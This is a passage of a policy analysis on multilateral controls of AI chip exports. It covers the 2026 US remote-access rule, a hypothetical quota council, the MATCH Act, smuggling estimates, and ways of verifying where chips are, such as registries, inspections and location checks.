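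The national cap was therefore mostly a limit on medium-sized buyers without approval. Small buyers got round it legally, and the biggest could negotiate their way past it. The cap was a reasonable way to make large operators accept inspection, because a company gained a great deal by applying for approval, but it was a poor way to limit how much computing a country could have.

#### Objections and repeal

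The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. Two commissioners said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that letting the whole EU buy chips without limits would best serve American interests. Their complaint had some merit. The American government had put countries in the middle tier because it believed they had not yet adopted controls like its own, but EU members share a single control list, and a chip in Germany could be moved freely to Poland.

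Nvidia called the rule "misguided". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted to keep the security requirements but drop the limits on quantity, which he thought would drive middle-tier countries to Chinese suppliers. That argument was weak in the short run, since Huawei can't make enough chips even for China. But a government planning data centres for the next decade might reasonably have started looking for a supplier that would not limit its purchases.

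On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration told BIS staff not to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies as background to the decision. The Commerce Department later called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Digital Watch's *AI chips exports face tighter US oversight under new proposal*, but by then the department was considering a system that would apply more scrutiny to larger orders.

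The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. During that time the text appeared to require a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but officials enforced the older, narrower requirement. In July 2026 BIS used the unenforced text as the legal basis for controlling chips going to the UAE. It repealed the country tiers, the allocations and the data-centre approvals on 19 November 2026.

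### The American rule since November 2026

The new rule is a response to Chinese companies renting chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as American controls on China tightened. Data centres there could rent the chips to Chinese customers, apparently without breaking American law.

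#### The data-centre test

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 760.

Just 330 or so of Nvidia's newer B200s would be enough to reach the threshold. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the threshold is less than half the size of the small-order exemption in the Diffusion Rule.

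The total covers all such customers, so ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit. Sites that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers customers from other countries who train or supply models for a Chinese company. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that the requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. A data centre that bought its chips years ago for local customers needs permission before it starts renting more than 760 of them to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk losing future supplies.

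The exporter must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide these records, the exporter is presumed to know that a violation is taking place, according to Holland & Knight.

One exemption lets a data centre rent out any amount of computing that is used only to rank or suggest products and content, as online shops and social media companies do, as long as the exporter reports it to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. The same chips can do both jobs, so BIS would have to rely on the data centre to notice if a customer switched to generating them.

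The threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use, regardless of how long the customer uses them. At full speed with 8-bit numbers, 760 H100s could do the arithmetic of DeepSeek-R1's training in about a month, though the training would take considerably longer in practice. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. This would not help much with training a large model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly over the internet, but it would work well for answering users' questions, since each question needs only one or a few servers. Egan and Heim's idea of counting a customer's total operations would treat short and long rentals more sensibly, but cloud companies would have to pool their records to catch a customer that used several of them.

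BIS also relies on an older provision that bars unlicensed exports "for an entity" based in China. BIS says this has always covered a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing. A data centre with 500 H100s that rented 300 to a Chinese company would therefore need a licence, even though it would be well under 12 million TPP.

This reading surprised many companies. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS now wants companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule, because BIS had earlier supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, and Congress never passed it. Council members could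 avoid the problem by writing rented computing into their export laws before agreeing on any limit.

#### Country rules

The table shows how the new requirements combine with the older ones.

| Where the chips are going | Licence needed? | Officials' starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Most allies, such as Germany, Poland and Japan | Only if the buyer's parent or the data centre's customers trigger one | Case by case under the data-centre test |
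| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient has an American parent | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless every recipient is on an approved list | Approve |
| Other controlled countries without an arms embargo, such as Saudi Arabia | Yes | Approve |
| China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | Yes | Refuse, with case-by-case review for some chips going to China |

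Washington chose the five countries because it considers them likely routes for smuggling. Officials judge each application partly by how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS. The commerce secretary can add more countries.

Under the American exemption, a Malaysian university needs a licence to buy eight H100s for a laboratory, while the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company can import 10,000 without one. In exchange for the exemption, National Law Review reports, the exporter has to send BIS a monthly report giving the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Each report is due on the first business day of the following month. A council could use the same form for every buyer and build most of a chip registry from the data.

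For the UAE, the approved list includes the Emirati government, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The list doesn't override the separate restrictions on Chinese customers. The rules are looser for the UAE than for Singapore, although both belong to Pax Silica. Washington seems to be rewarding the UAE as much for its agreements with the US government as for the quality of its controls.

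#### Chip designers

Someone who cannot buy AI chips might design their own and pay a contract manufacturer such as TSMC to make them. US rules therefore classify designers as well as buyers. "Approved" designers are companies that BIS has vetted individually. "Authorised" designers qualify mainly because they are based in Taiwan or in certain countries friendly to the United States.

Since November a manufacturer needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world unless the chips' designer is approved or authorised. The rule also makes it harder for a factory to show that a chip from a designer in a controlled country, or in one of the five, is too weak to need a licence. BIS (2026) extended the deadline for seeking approval to 31 December 2026, and applicants may count as authorised for 180 days. This does not help Israeli companies, which cannot qualify as authorised, according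 to Holland & Knight. Israel has a large chip-design industry and had just signed the San Francisco Declaration.

### A quota for a middle-income country

Suppose a council wants to keep chips from reaching dangerous users or leaking to a rival. It has to set a quota for a country of 50 million people that trades with both the United States and China. The country has an export control law but only a dozen licensing officers.

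The council might allow the country 20,000 H100-equivalents a year, or about 317 million TPP. That is two-fifths of the Diffusion Rule's three-year allocation and less than 0.1 per cent of Nvidia's expected shipments in 2026. The council could divide buyers into three classes.

| Class | Limit for each buyer, in H100-equivalents a year | Conditions | Total for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small buyers | 250 | Proof of owners, site and electricity supply; no licence | 5,000 |
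| Licensed buyers | 3,000 | Licence, list of large customers, yearly audit | 15,000 |
| Certified operators | Set individually | Inspection by the council, delivery in instalments | Outside the quota |

A buyer with 250 H100s would need more than six years at full speed to do 10²⁶ operations, the common threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. The council could therefore reasonably approve small buyers with few checks.

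A university that wants 200 H100s for medical research could buy them without a licence as a small buyer. They would cost nearly $7 million at the chip's 2022 price, so few universities would reach the small-buyer limit. But ten universities that wanted to share a computer with 2,000 chips would need a licence, even for research that each could do separately without one. The council could fix this by letting public research institutions combine their small-buyer limits.

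Now suppose a state-owned cloud company wants 12,000 chips. As a licensed buyer it could have only 3,000, and four such companies asking for 3,000 each would leave the rest of the country with a fifth of the licensed total. The company should therefore apply to become a certified operator. The council could deliver the chips in four instalments of 3,000, sending each one only after its inspectors had checked the previous one. If the company misused the first batch, it would lose the other 9,000. The inspectors would need to come from outside the country, since the government that owns the company also runs the licensing office. They would also need to see the company's customer records, because renting just over 6 per cent of its chips to Chinese companies would take it past the American threshold.

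A shell company set up to hide the real buyer might order 240 H100s and apply as a small buyer. Thirty servers holding that many chips can draw around 300 kilowatts, so the council would ask for an electricity contract of that size. A careless smuggler would fail this check, but a more careful one would pass it by renting a warehouse with enough power, then move the chips out after delivery.

The country's total for small buyers limits how many chips shell companies can get. Twenty of them could take 4,800 chips, whereas under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption they could have bought about 34,000 in a year. But they would use up nearly all of the small-buyer total, and the university might find nothing left when it applied in the autumn. The council could limit companies less than two years old to 50 chips until they had shown those chips running at the declared site. Twenty shell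 companies would then get 1,000 chips at first. A genuine start-up would face the same limit, and it would probably rent computing from the state cloud company instead.

### Mistakes and appeals

Any check will refuse some honest buyers and approve some dishonest ones. Suppose 200 companies and universities apply as small buyers and ten are shells. A check that catches 80 per cent of the shells and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the honest applicants would refuse eight shells and nine or ten honest buyers. More than half of the refusals would be mistakes, because honest applicants are much more common. A stricter check that caught nine shells but wrongly stopped 20 per cent of the honest applicants would refuse 38 honest buyers, so the council would turn away 28 or 29 more of them to keep 240 more chips from a smuggler.

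Whether that is worth it depends on the council's aim. The two shells that pass the milder check would get a total of 480 H100s, a tiny number compared with the estimated 660,000 smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A council that aims to deny chips to a rival should accept the loss and focus on large orders. The draft treaty to stop superintelligence would let nobody keep more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site, so under that treaty the same 480 chips would be a serious breach.

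With so many mistaken refusals, buyers need a quick way to challenge them. The closest American model is the process for adding other companies in the UAE to the approved list. An applicant asks BIS, the commerce secretary consults the secretary of state and the national security adviser and decides within 30 days, and BIS tells the applicant within five days. The deadlines are good, but senior political officials make the decision, and they may also be thinking about trade deals.

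The council could keep the 30 days and give appeals to a panel of three officials from member states other than the buyer's and the supplier's. The licensing office would have to give its reasons in writing. Some refusals will rest on secret intelligence, and the panel should see it even if the buyer gets only a summary. A buyer could have 50 chips while waiting for an answer.

A buyer should also be able to move up without arguing that it was wrongly classified. For example, a licensed buyer with two clean yearly audits could apply for certification. For countries, the council could publish tests based on two factors that American officials already weigh, effective export controls and cooperation with inspectors. It might promote a country that answered 90 per cent of shipment-check requests within 30 days. Governments would then know what they had to do, which those in the Diffusion Rule's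 middle tier largely had to guess.

Buyers will also worry about being moved down a class. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) cite Washington's sudden restriction of Anthropic's models in June 2026 to argue that countries without their own leading AI developers, even allies, can lose access within days. They recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access and pool their computing with their neighbours. The council could promise 90 days' notice before it moved a country down a class, except where it had evidence that chips were being diverted. The country's ordinary quota would still apply during those 90 days, because it might otherwise rush to buy.

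Pooling would also make inspection easier for the council. If three neighbouring countries with quotas of 20,000 chips each put half of their chips in one certified data centre, inspectors could check 30,000 chips at a single site. The host could cut off the other two countries, so they would probably want the council to hold some of the host's own future deliveries as security.

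## Getting states to apply the rules and checking where chips go

The council would have no licensing or customs officers, so national governments would have to apply its buyer classes and quotas. Somebody would also have to check that the chips stayed where they were licensed to go.

### One order from application to installation

The state-owned cloud company wanted 12,000 chips, which the council would release 3,000 at a time. The first instalment would be 375 servers with eight H100s each. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* mentions a purchase of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. At that price, the instalment would cost about $106 million.

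| Step | Who acts | What they do | Does this happen today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Exporter | Finds the list entry, checks the buyer's owners, site and electricity contract, and applies | Yes, apart from the electricity contract |
| Class and quota | Council | Confirms the buyer's class, the number of chips it may still have and any refusals by other members | Only the sharing of refusals |
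| Licence | National agency | Approves or refuses, and sets conditions | Yes |
| Departure | Customs in the exporting country | Compares the shipment with the licence | Yes, mostly on paper |
| Arrival | Customs in the buyer's country | Confirms that 375 servers came in | In some cases |
| Installation | Buyer | Reports each chip's serial number and location | No international registry exists |
| Inspection | The council's inspectors | Visit the site before the next instalment leaves | American officials visit some sites |

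The order may need two licences, one American and one Taiwanese, if the servers leave from Taiwan. American law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. But Taiwanese customs officers enforce Taiwanese law, so if Washington refused its licence and Taipei did not, nobody at the port would have to stop the shipment. The American government could punish the companies later.

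Officials know much less once the servers have left the exporting country. The licensing agency has the buyer's promise, and customs in the buyer's country may have a record of arrival, but neither shows that the servers are in the racks. Ansari points out that chip export controls rely on governments being able to verify the end use after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but don't themselves enable governments to do either.

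The council could close part of this gap with ordinary bookkeeping. If every office used the same order number, council staff could match departures with arrivals and installations. For example, if 375 servers left Taiwan and the buyer registered only 340, the staff could ask about the other 35 within weeks.

### Sharing refusals

Wassenaar's members may approve a sale that another member has refused, and at most have to report it afterwards. The Australia Group and the missile regime have a stricter "no undercut" rule, under which a member consults the government that refused before it approves essentially the same sale. The EU's dual-use regulation also requires member states to do this, and a government that goes ahead anyway must explain its decision to the others. The government that refused cannot veto the sale under any of these rules.

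The rule would matter much more for chipmaking tools than for AI chips, because American companies design most AI chips and Washington already has a say over nearly every sale of them. If the United States refused to let an American company sell an etching machine to a Chinese factory, for example, Japan would have to consult Washington before licensing the sale of a similar Japanese machine.

Consultation works only if both countries require a licence. If Japan did not require one for that type of machine, the manufacturer would not apply, and Japanese officials might not hear of the sale. The rule therefore depends on a common control list.

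Under a quota system, governments would also need to record more clearly why they refused an export. Other members should not treat a university that applied after the small-buyer quota ran out as a risk, as they would a suspected shell company. Each refusal notice could give one of three or four standard reasons, with the intelligence behind it available on request.

Members might also use refusals to hurt competitors, as CoCom members suspected one another of doing. The council could limit consultations to 30 days and publish how many sales each member refused and how many of those another member then approved. A member that kept undercutting the others without good reason could lose the licence-free trade suggested for members that follow the common rules.

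### What allied governments have the power to do

CSIS's early 2025 study *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* compares American export control powers with those of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

| Kind of control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Yes, including goods the regimes do not list | Yes, including goods the regimes do not list |
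| Named buyers | The Entity List, a blacklist that includes Huawei | None in the EU, which has to use sanctions; narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| End use | Weapons, and making advanced chips in China | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses; the EU may have more room |
| Services | Helping to make advanced chips in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent |

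Allied governments can control chips and tools that multilateral regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement have not listed. The Netherlands did so in June 2023 under an article of the EU's dual-use regulation that allows national controls for public security. Japan controlled 23 types of chipmaking equipment that year under a 1949 law. Both governments had already controlled items outside the Wassenaar list when CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* claimed that neither could.

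The other rows show the main problem for a council. An ally can require a licence for a chip but may have no legal way to stop its citizens from repairing machines in a Chinese factory. Some governments use other laws instead. South Korea, for example, has blocked technology transfers to China under a law that protects industrial secrets. The law on named buyers can also change quickly. Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list in June 2025, after the study appeared.

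The CSIS study uses a dispute between Japan and South Korea to show what happens without a rule on goods made abroad. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis, Japanese companies legally moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, which largely defeated the purpose of the requirement. A council that controlled only exports from its members' territory would have the same problem with any company that could build a plant elsewhere. Moving production is hard for EUV machines but much easier for server assembly.

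Governments also need enough staff to apply the law. *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that BIS has lost many staff, including experts who had negotiated earlier deals with allies, and has sharply cut their contact with foreign governments. The EU has no central agency that enforces export controls, so each member state polices its own exporters. A small group of engineers on the council's staff could help national offices classify difficult machines, but it could not replace investigators who speak the local language and can search a warehouse.

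Allies and Washington differ in how they review license applications, as well as in legal power and staff. The CSIS study cites a report that Japan did not adopt a presumption of denial for its 2023 controls, while American officials generally start from one for chips bound for China. Governments with identical control lists can therefore make opposite licensing decisions, so the council should compare approval rates as well as laws.

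### Backfilling in chipmaking equipment

The United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced plans for their own controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up 72 per cent from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data cited in the CSIS study. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

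This is good evidence that Chinese factories stocked up before the allied rules began. It is weaker evidence of backfilling, because ASML's lithography machines have no American competitor. ASML earned about €9.5 billion in China in 2025, or 29 per cent of its sales, according to the company's annual report as quoted by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Those sales helped Chinese factories but did not replace sales by American companies. Backfilling is more likely in etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with the American companies Lam Research and Applied Materials. Measuring it would require knowing which Chinese orders the American companies lost and who filled them.

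Countries' controls differ most clearly on servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron can maintain machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while American toolmakers may not. These machines need constant adjustment and new parts, so a ban on selling them is only partly effective if servicing continues.

ChinaTalk says that an allied company may get as much as 25 per cent of its income from servicing tools in China. That looks much too high for ASML, whose worldwide service business brought in €8.19 billion in 2025, or 25.1 per cent of its sales. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its total sales in 2026, so it is already less dependent on China than it was.

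### The MATCH Act

Some members of Congress want to force allies to close these gaps. In April 2026 senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Under the Senate version, in the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the process would run as follows:

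- Within 60 days the Commerce and State departments would list the essential equipment and the Chinese factories that the controls should cover.
- They would immediately ask allied supplier governments to refuse licences for that equipment anywhere in China, and for sales to the listed factories or servicing there. Existing factories with owners from outside China and the other countries of concern would escape the countrywide ban.
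- After 150 days they would certify, country by country, whether each ally had done so. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking concrete steps.
- If an ally had not matched the controls, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to its companies. Any American content at all could bring a product under those rules, as could a chip made with American technology.

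Washington could lift its rules once the ally had equivalent ones. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its controls.

The 150-day deadline is tight. In 2023 Japan took about four months from its announcement to enforcement and the Netherlands about six. The Dutch would have missed the deadline without the extension, even though they had already decided to act. The EU needed about seven months for its latest additions to the common list. The House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets a longer timetable of 240 days, with one extension of up to 60, and would expire after five years.

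#### The sponsors' case

The bill's supporters make two main arguments in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts. They say that controls on named Chinese companies are easy to evade through front companies, so they want controls on the whole country. They also say that American companies have given up sales that allied companies then made. The announcement includes no figures for lost sales, but it does include a statement by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, the second largest Japanese one and the third largest American one. American companies are therefore still selling a great deal of it there.

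The sponsors describe the deadline as leverage for diplomacy, and the Senate text calls an agreement with positive incentives "the best and most sustainable path". ChinaTalk adds that negotiations with the Netherlands and Japan have gone on since the Biden administration, so the demand is not a surprise.

#### The objections

The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 18 November 2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to *Roundup* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. He wanted the bill taken out of the annual American defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The next day ten Dutch lawmakers proposed that the European Commission publicly reject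 the provisions that reach beyond American territory.

Global Times, relaying Reuters and Bloomberg, reports how the dispute spread. On 30 November Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that there was "no leakage" from the EU's own system. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said all EU instruments remained available but Paris would not react impulsively. On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and President Macron spoke of European solidarity with members under economic pressure.

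The sovereignty objection is stronger than the claim that there is no leakage. The EU may well enforce its own rules properly, but the United States is complaining about sales and servicing that those rules allow.

There are also practical objections. *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that China could retaliate against the Netherlands by withholding minerals, and that cutting off Chinese memory makers would worsen the global memory chip shortage. ASML's finance chief said in October that the law would speed up China's development of rival technology. Chinese competition seems distant for ASML's best machines, since China's lithography industry meets only about 1 per cent of the country's needs. It seems much nearer in etching and deposition tools, where ChinaTalk judges Chinese companies to be at or close to the level that advanced chips require.

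The effect on Chinese factories is uncertain. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to stop working within a year without foreign servicing. But it also notes that most of the field engineers are Chinese and would probably stay, and that local suppliers could replace some parts.

The Reagan administration tried this kind of pressure in 1982, when it ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the order within months. The allies' position is weaker this time because ASML needs American parts, but if Congress passes the law, they will have more reason to design equipment without those parts.

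#### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act has almost certainly entered the defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed the day before to include it. It is accompanied by the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking. Congress had not yet published or passed the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Negotiators softened the ban on servicing, so that allied companies would need American permission.

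A council would be an obvious way to produce controls that allies had agreed on, and the threat of the law might push them to join. But the law would also limit what the American delegation could negotiate. If American law required allied controls to have the same practical effect as American ones, the delegation could not offer a weaker common rule on chipmaking tools in exchange for stricter enforcement.

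### How many chips go astray

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers start from known cases and estimate how many they have missed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) did this with a probabilistic model and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median estimate implies that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, and the full range is 1 to 40 per cent.

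Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reports pointed to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing. The low end of the range implies that almost every case has already come to light, and the median implies that fewer than half have.

The two medians measure different things over different periods, so comparing them does not show that smuggling grew. Both also depend heavily on how much hidden trade the researchers think there is for each known case. Still, the evidence that the total is large is solid, because the known cases alone come to about 300,000.

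Trade records provide a separate check on where chips go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap were all H100 servers at the price in the California case below, it would amount to about 91,000 chips. But some of the servers may have been ordinary ones, and trade statistics often disagree for harmless reasons. For example, one country may record where goods were made while its partner records the first port they went to.

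Prosecutors have brought several large cases in 2026:

- In March they charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over about $2.5 billion of AI servers. A contractor pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant.
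- On 1 October they arrested the owner of a California technology company over more than $300 million of servers, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced.
- Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

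The California charges reached court about two years after the shipments they concern, which took place in 2023 and 2024. The Taiwanese case may be more encouraging for a council because it shows a supplier government other than the United States using its own courts.

### What the checks can establish

#### Visits

American officials already visit some buyers. A visit can show that certain machines were at a site on a given day, but not that they stayed there or what anyone computed on them.

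An inspection can also fail to reveal that chips are missing. In the Super Micro case, the indictment accuses the contractor of deceiving a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect servers that had already gone to China. Inspectors therefore need to choose for themselves which machines to examine and confirm each one's identity electronically.

Inspectors do not have to examine every server. Suppose 38 of the cloud company's 375 servers, about a tenth, are missing or fake. An inspector who picks 30 at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only four are missing, the chance falls to 28 per cent. Sampling will therefore usually catch a company that has sold off a large part of its order, but will often miss one that has sold a few machines. That is probably good enough for a council worried about a rival's total computing power.

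#### A registry

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and declared location. No international registry exists, but researchers can already learn a lot about who owns chips from public sources. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, which leaves about 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder, and Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

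The council could start by registering new chips only, and the registry would still fill up quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that went on and owners kept their old chips, the registry would cover

1 − 1 ÷ 2.5 = 60 per cent

of the world's AI computing power after one year and 84 per cent after two. The chips smuggled earlier would stay off the books, which matters much more for a cap on training than for a council that wants to slow a rival down.

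A registry holds only what owners declare. It gives the council a list of the chips that should be in a building, which inspectors can compare with the chips in the racks.

#### Location checks on the chip

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a message from a trusted server, signed with a secret key inside the chip. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

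distance ≤ (delay ÷ 2) × 300,000 kilometres per second

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in China, whose nearest province is some 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. If the answer takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, which is far enough to be in southern China, but the delay may only be due to a poor internet connection. The check works only if nobody has extracted the chip's key, and it doesn't show the council who is renting the chip.

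Such checks are starting to reach the market. On 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for American government audits, Eastland reports. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sold abroad. A council would want its own staff to receive the results too, because buyers in Malaysia or Brazil may object to a system that reports only to Washington.

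Checking what a chip is doing is much further off. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where nobody was trying to hide it. A tamper-resistant counter of operations on the chip would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. A council that capped training would need technology like this or permanent inspectors. The other two kinds of council could manage with visits, a registry and location checks.

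### Signs that the rules are failing

The council would need to spot possible violations before anyone is indicted. Most of the useful warning signs are mismatches between two sets of records that should agree. Each mismatch could have an innocent explanation, which the staff would have to rule out.

| Sign | Where it would show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A barred country records far more imports than its partner records exports | Customs statistics | Goods passing through a third port |
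| A country imports more chips than its data centres could power | Customs and electricity records | Chips in storage while a site is under construction |
| Many chips stop answering location checks | Registry | Repairs or a network fault |
| One member often approves what others have refused | Refusal notices | New information about the buyer |
| Orders jump between the announcement of a rule and its start | Licence applications | Ordinary growth in demand |
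| Controlled chips get cheaper in the barred country while official prices hold | Market reports | Buyers prefer a newer or domestic chip |

The council could begin with customs records, which already exist. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a tool that uses them to estimate each country's share of AI chip imports. The Malaysian figures were off by a factor of six, and this should have been questioned long before two years of data were added up.

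The number of prosecutions is harder to interpret. It may rise because smuggling has grown or investigators have improved, and fall because a government has stopped looking. The council would learn more from the share of known diversions that its own checks caught first. If journalists and informers had caught nearly all of them first, the visits and the registry would not be working.

The staff should also watch for members that refuse too few licences. A member that never refuses one may have only trustworthy customers, or it may have too few licensing officers and a minister who wants the sales. The staff could compare its decisions with those of members that sell to the same countries and ask to see a sample of the applications it approved.

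If two of these signs appeared for one country in the same quarter, the council could hold back the next instalment for that country's certified operators until inspectors had visited. The cloud company might be waiting for 3,000 chips despite having done nothing wrong, so the inspectors should have to arrive within 30 days.

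## Legitimacy and the objections of those left out

The cloud company could lose weeks because of warning signs in its country's records, under rules its government had no vote on. The government might accept the delay if it thought the council had a right to make those rules. The council would need that acceptance because it would rely on the country's customs officers to count servers and on the government to let inspectors in.

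### Consent, procedure and benefit

People who call an international rule legitimate can mean different things. Some mean that the states it affects agreed to it. Others mean that officials made it openly, listened to the people it affects and gave them a way to challenge it. Still others mean that it benefits people outside the group that wrote it, for instance by keeping nerve gas away from terrorists. Political scientists draw a similar distinction between input, throughput and output legitimacy.

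| | Did the affected states consent? | Is the procedure fair and open? | Who benefits besides the members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four export control regimes | Members did, and others copy the lists | Lists are public, but debates are secret and buyers cannot appeal | Everyone, if fewer weapons spread |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | 15 governments voted to bind every UN member | States send in reports that anyone can read | Nearly everyone |
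| A council to hold back a rival | Only the suppliers | Hard to open up without helping the rival | Few buyers |
| A council to stop dangerous users, with tiers | Suppliers vote, and buyers accept the rules in return for access | Peer review and appeals are possible | Most countries |
| A treaty capping AI training | Every party ratifies it | Depends on the inspectors | Everyone, if the danger is real |

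Governments often have less choice about adopting export controls than it appears. Singapore and Israel copy the Wassenaar lists by choice, but a country that wants American technology has good reason to copy them. A treaty capping AI training could put governments under more pressure. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes international limits on the most powerful AI, under which countries that signed could get technical support and those that did not would lose access to high-end hardware.

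When the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, India and other governments complained that 15 countries were making law for the whole world, but hardly anyone disputed the aim of keeping nuclear material from terrorists. A chip council could not count on the same agreement about its aim, so it would need to do better on consent and procedure.

### China's case at the United Nations

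China has argued the buyers' case more persistently than anyone else. Since 2021 it has sponsored four UN General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful use of technology, all with the same title. The first, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), passed by 78 votes to 53 with 32 abstentions. Those 78 countries are 40 per cent of the UN's members.

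In the UN General Assembly's 2024 text, members recognised an "inalienable right" of all states to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and technology for peaceful purposes. They noted with concern the "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports to developing countries, and attempts to impose them through non-proliferation arrangements. They wanted such arrangements to be "transparent and inclusive". They also accepted that nobody should abuse the right in order to spread weapons.

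The wording about an inalienable right and the fullest possible exchange comes from Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where it applies to nuclear energy. Countries without nuclear weapons got that promise in return for agreeing not to acquire them and accepting inspections. The resolution extends the promise to technology in general without requiring a similar commitment, and no treaty gives a country a right to AI chips. The resolution is also not binding. It urges governments to drop only those restrictions that are incompatible with their existing obligations, and neither the US nor the Chinese government thinks its own restrictions are incompatible.

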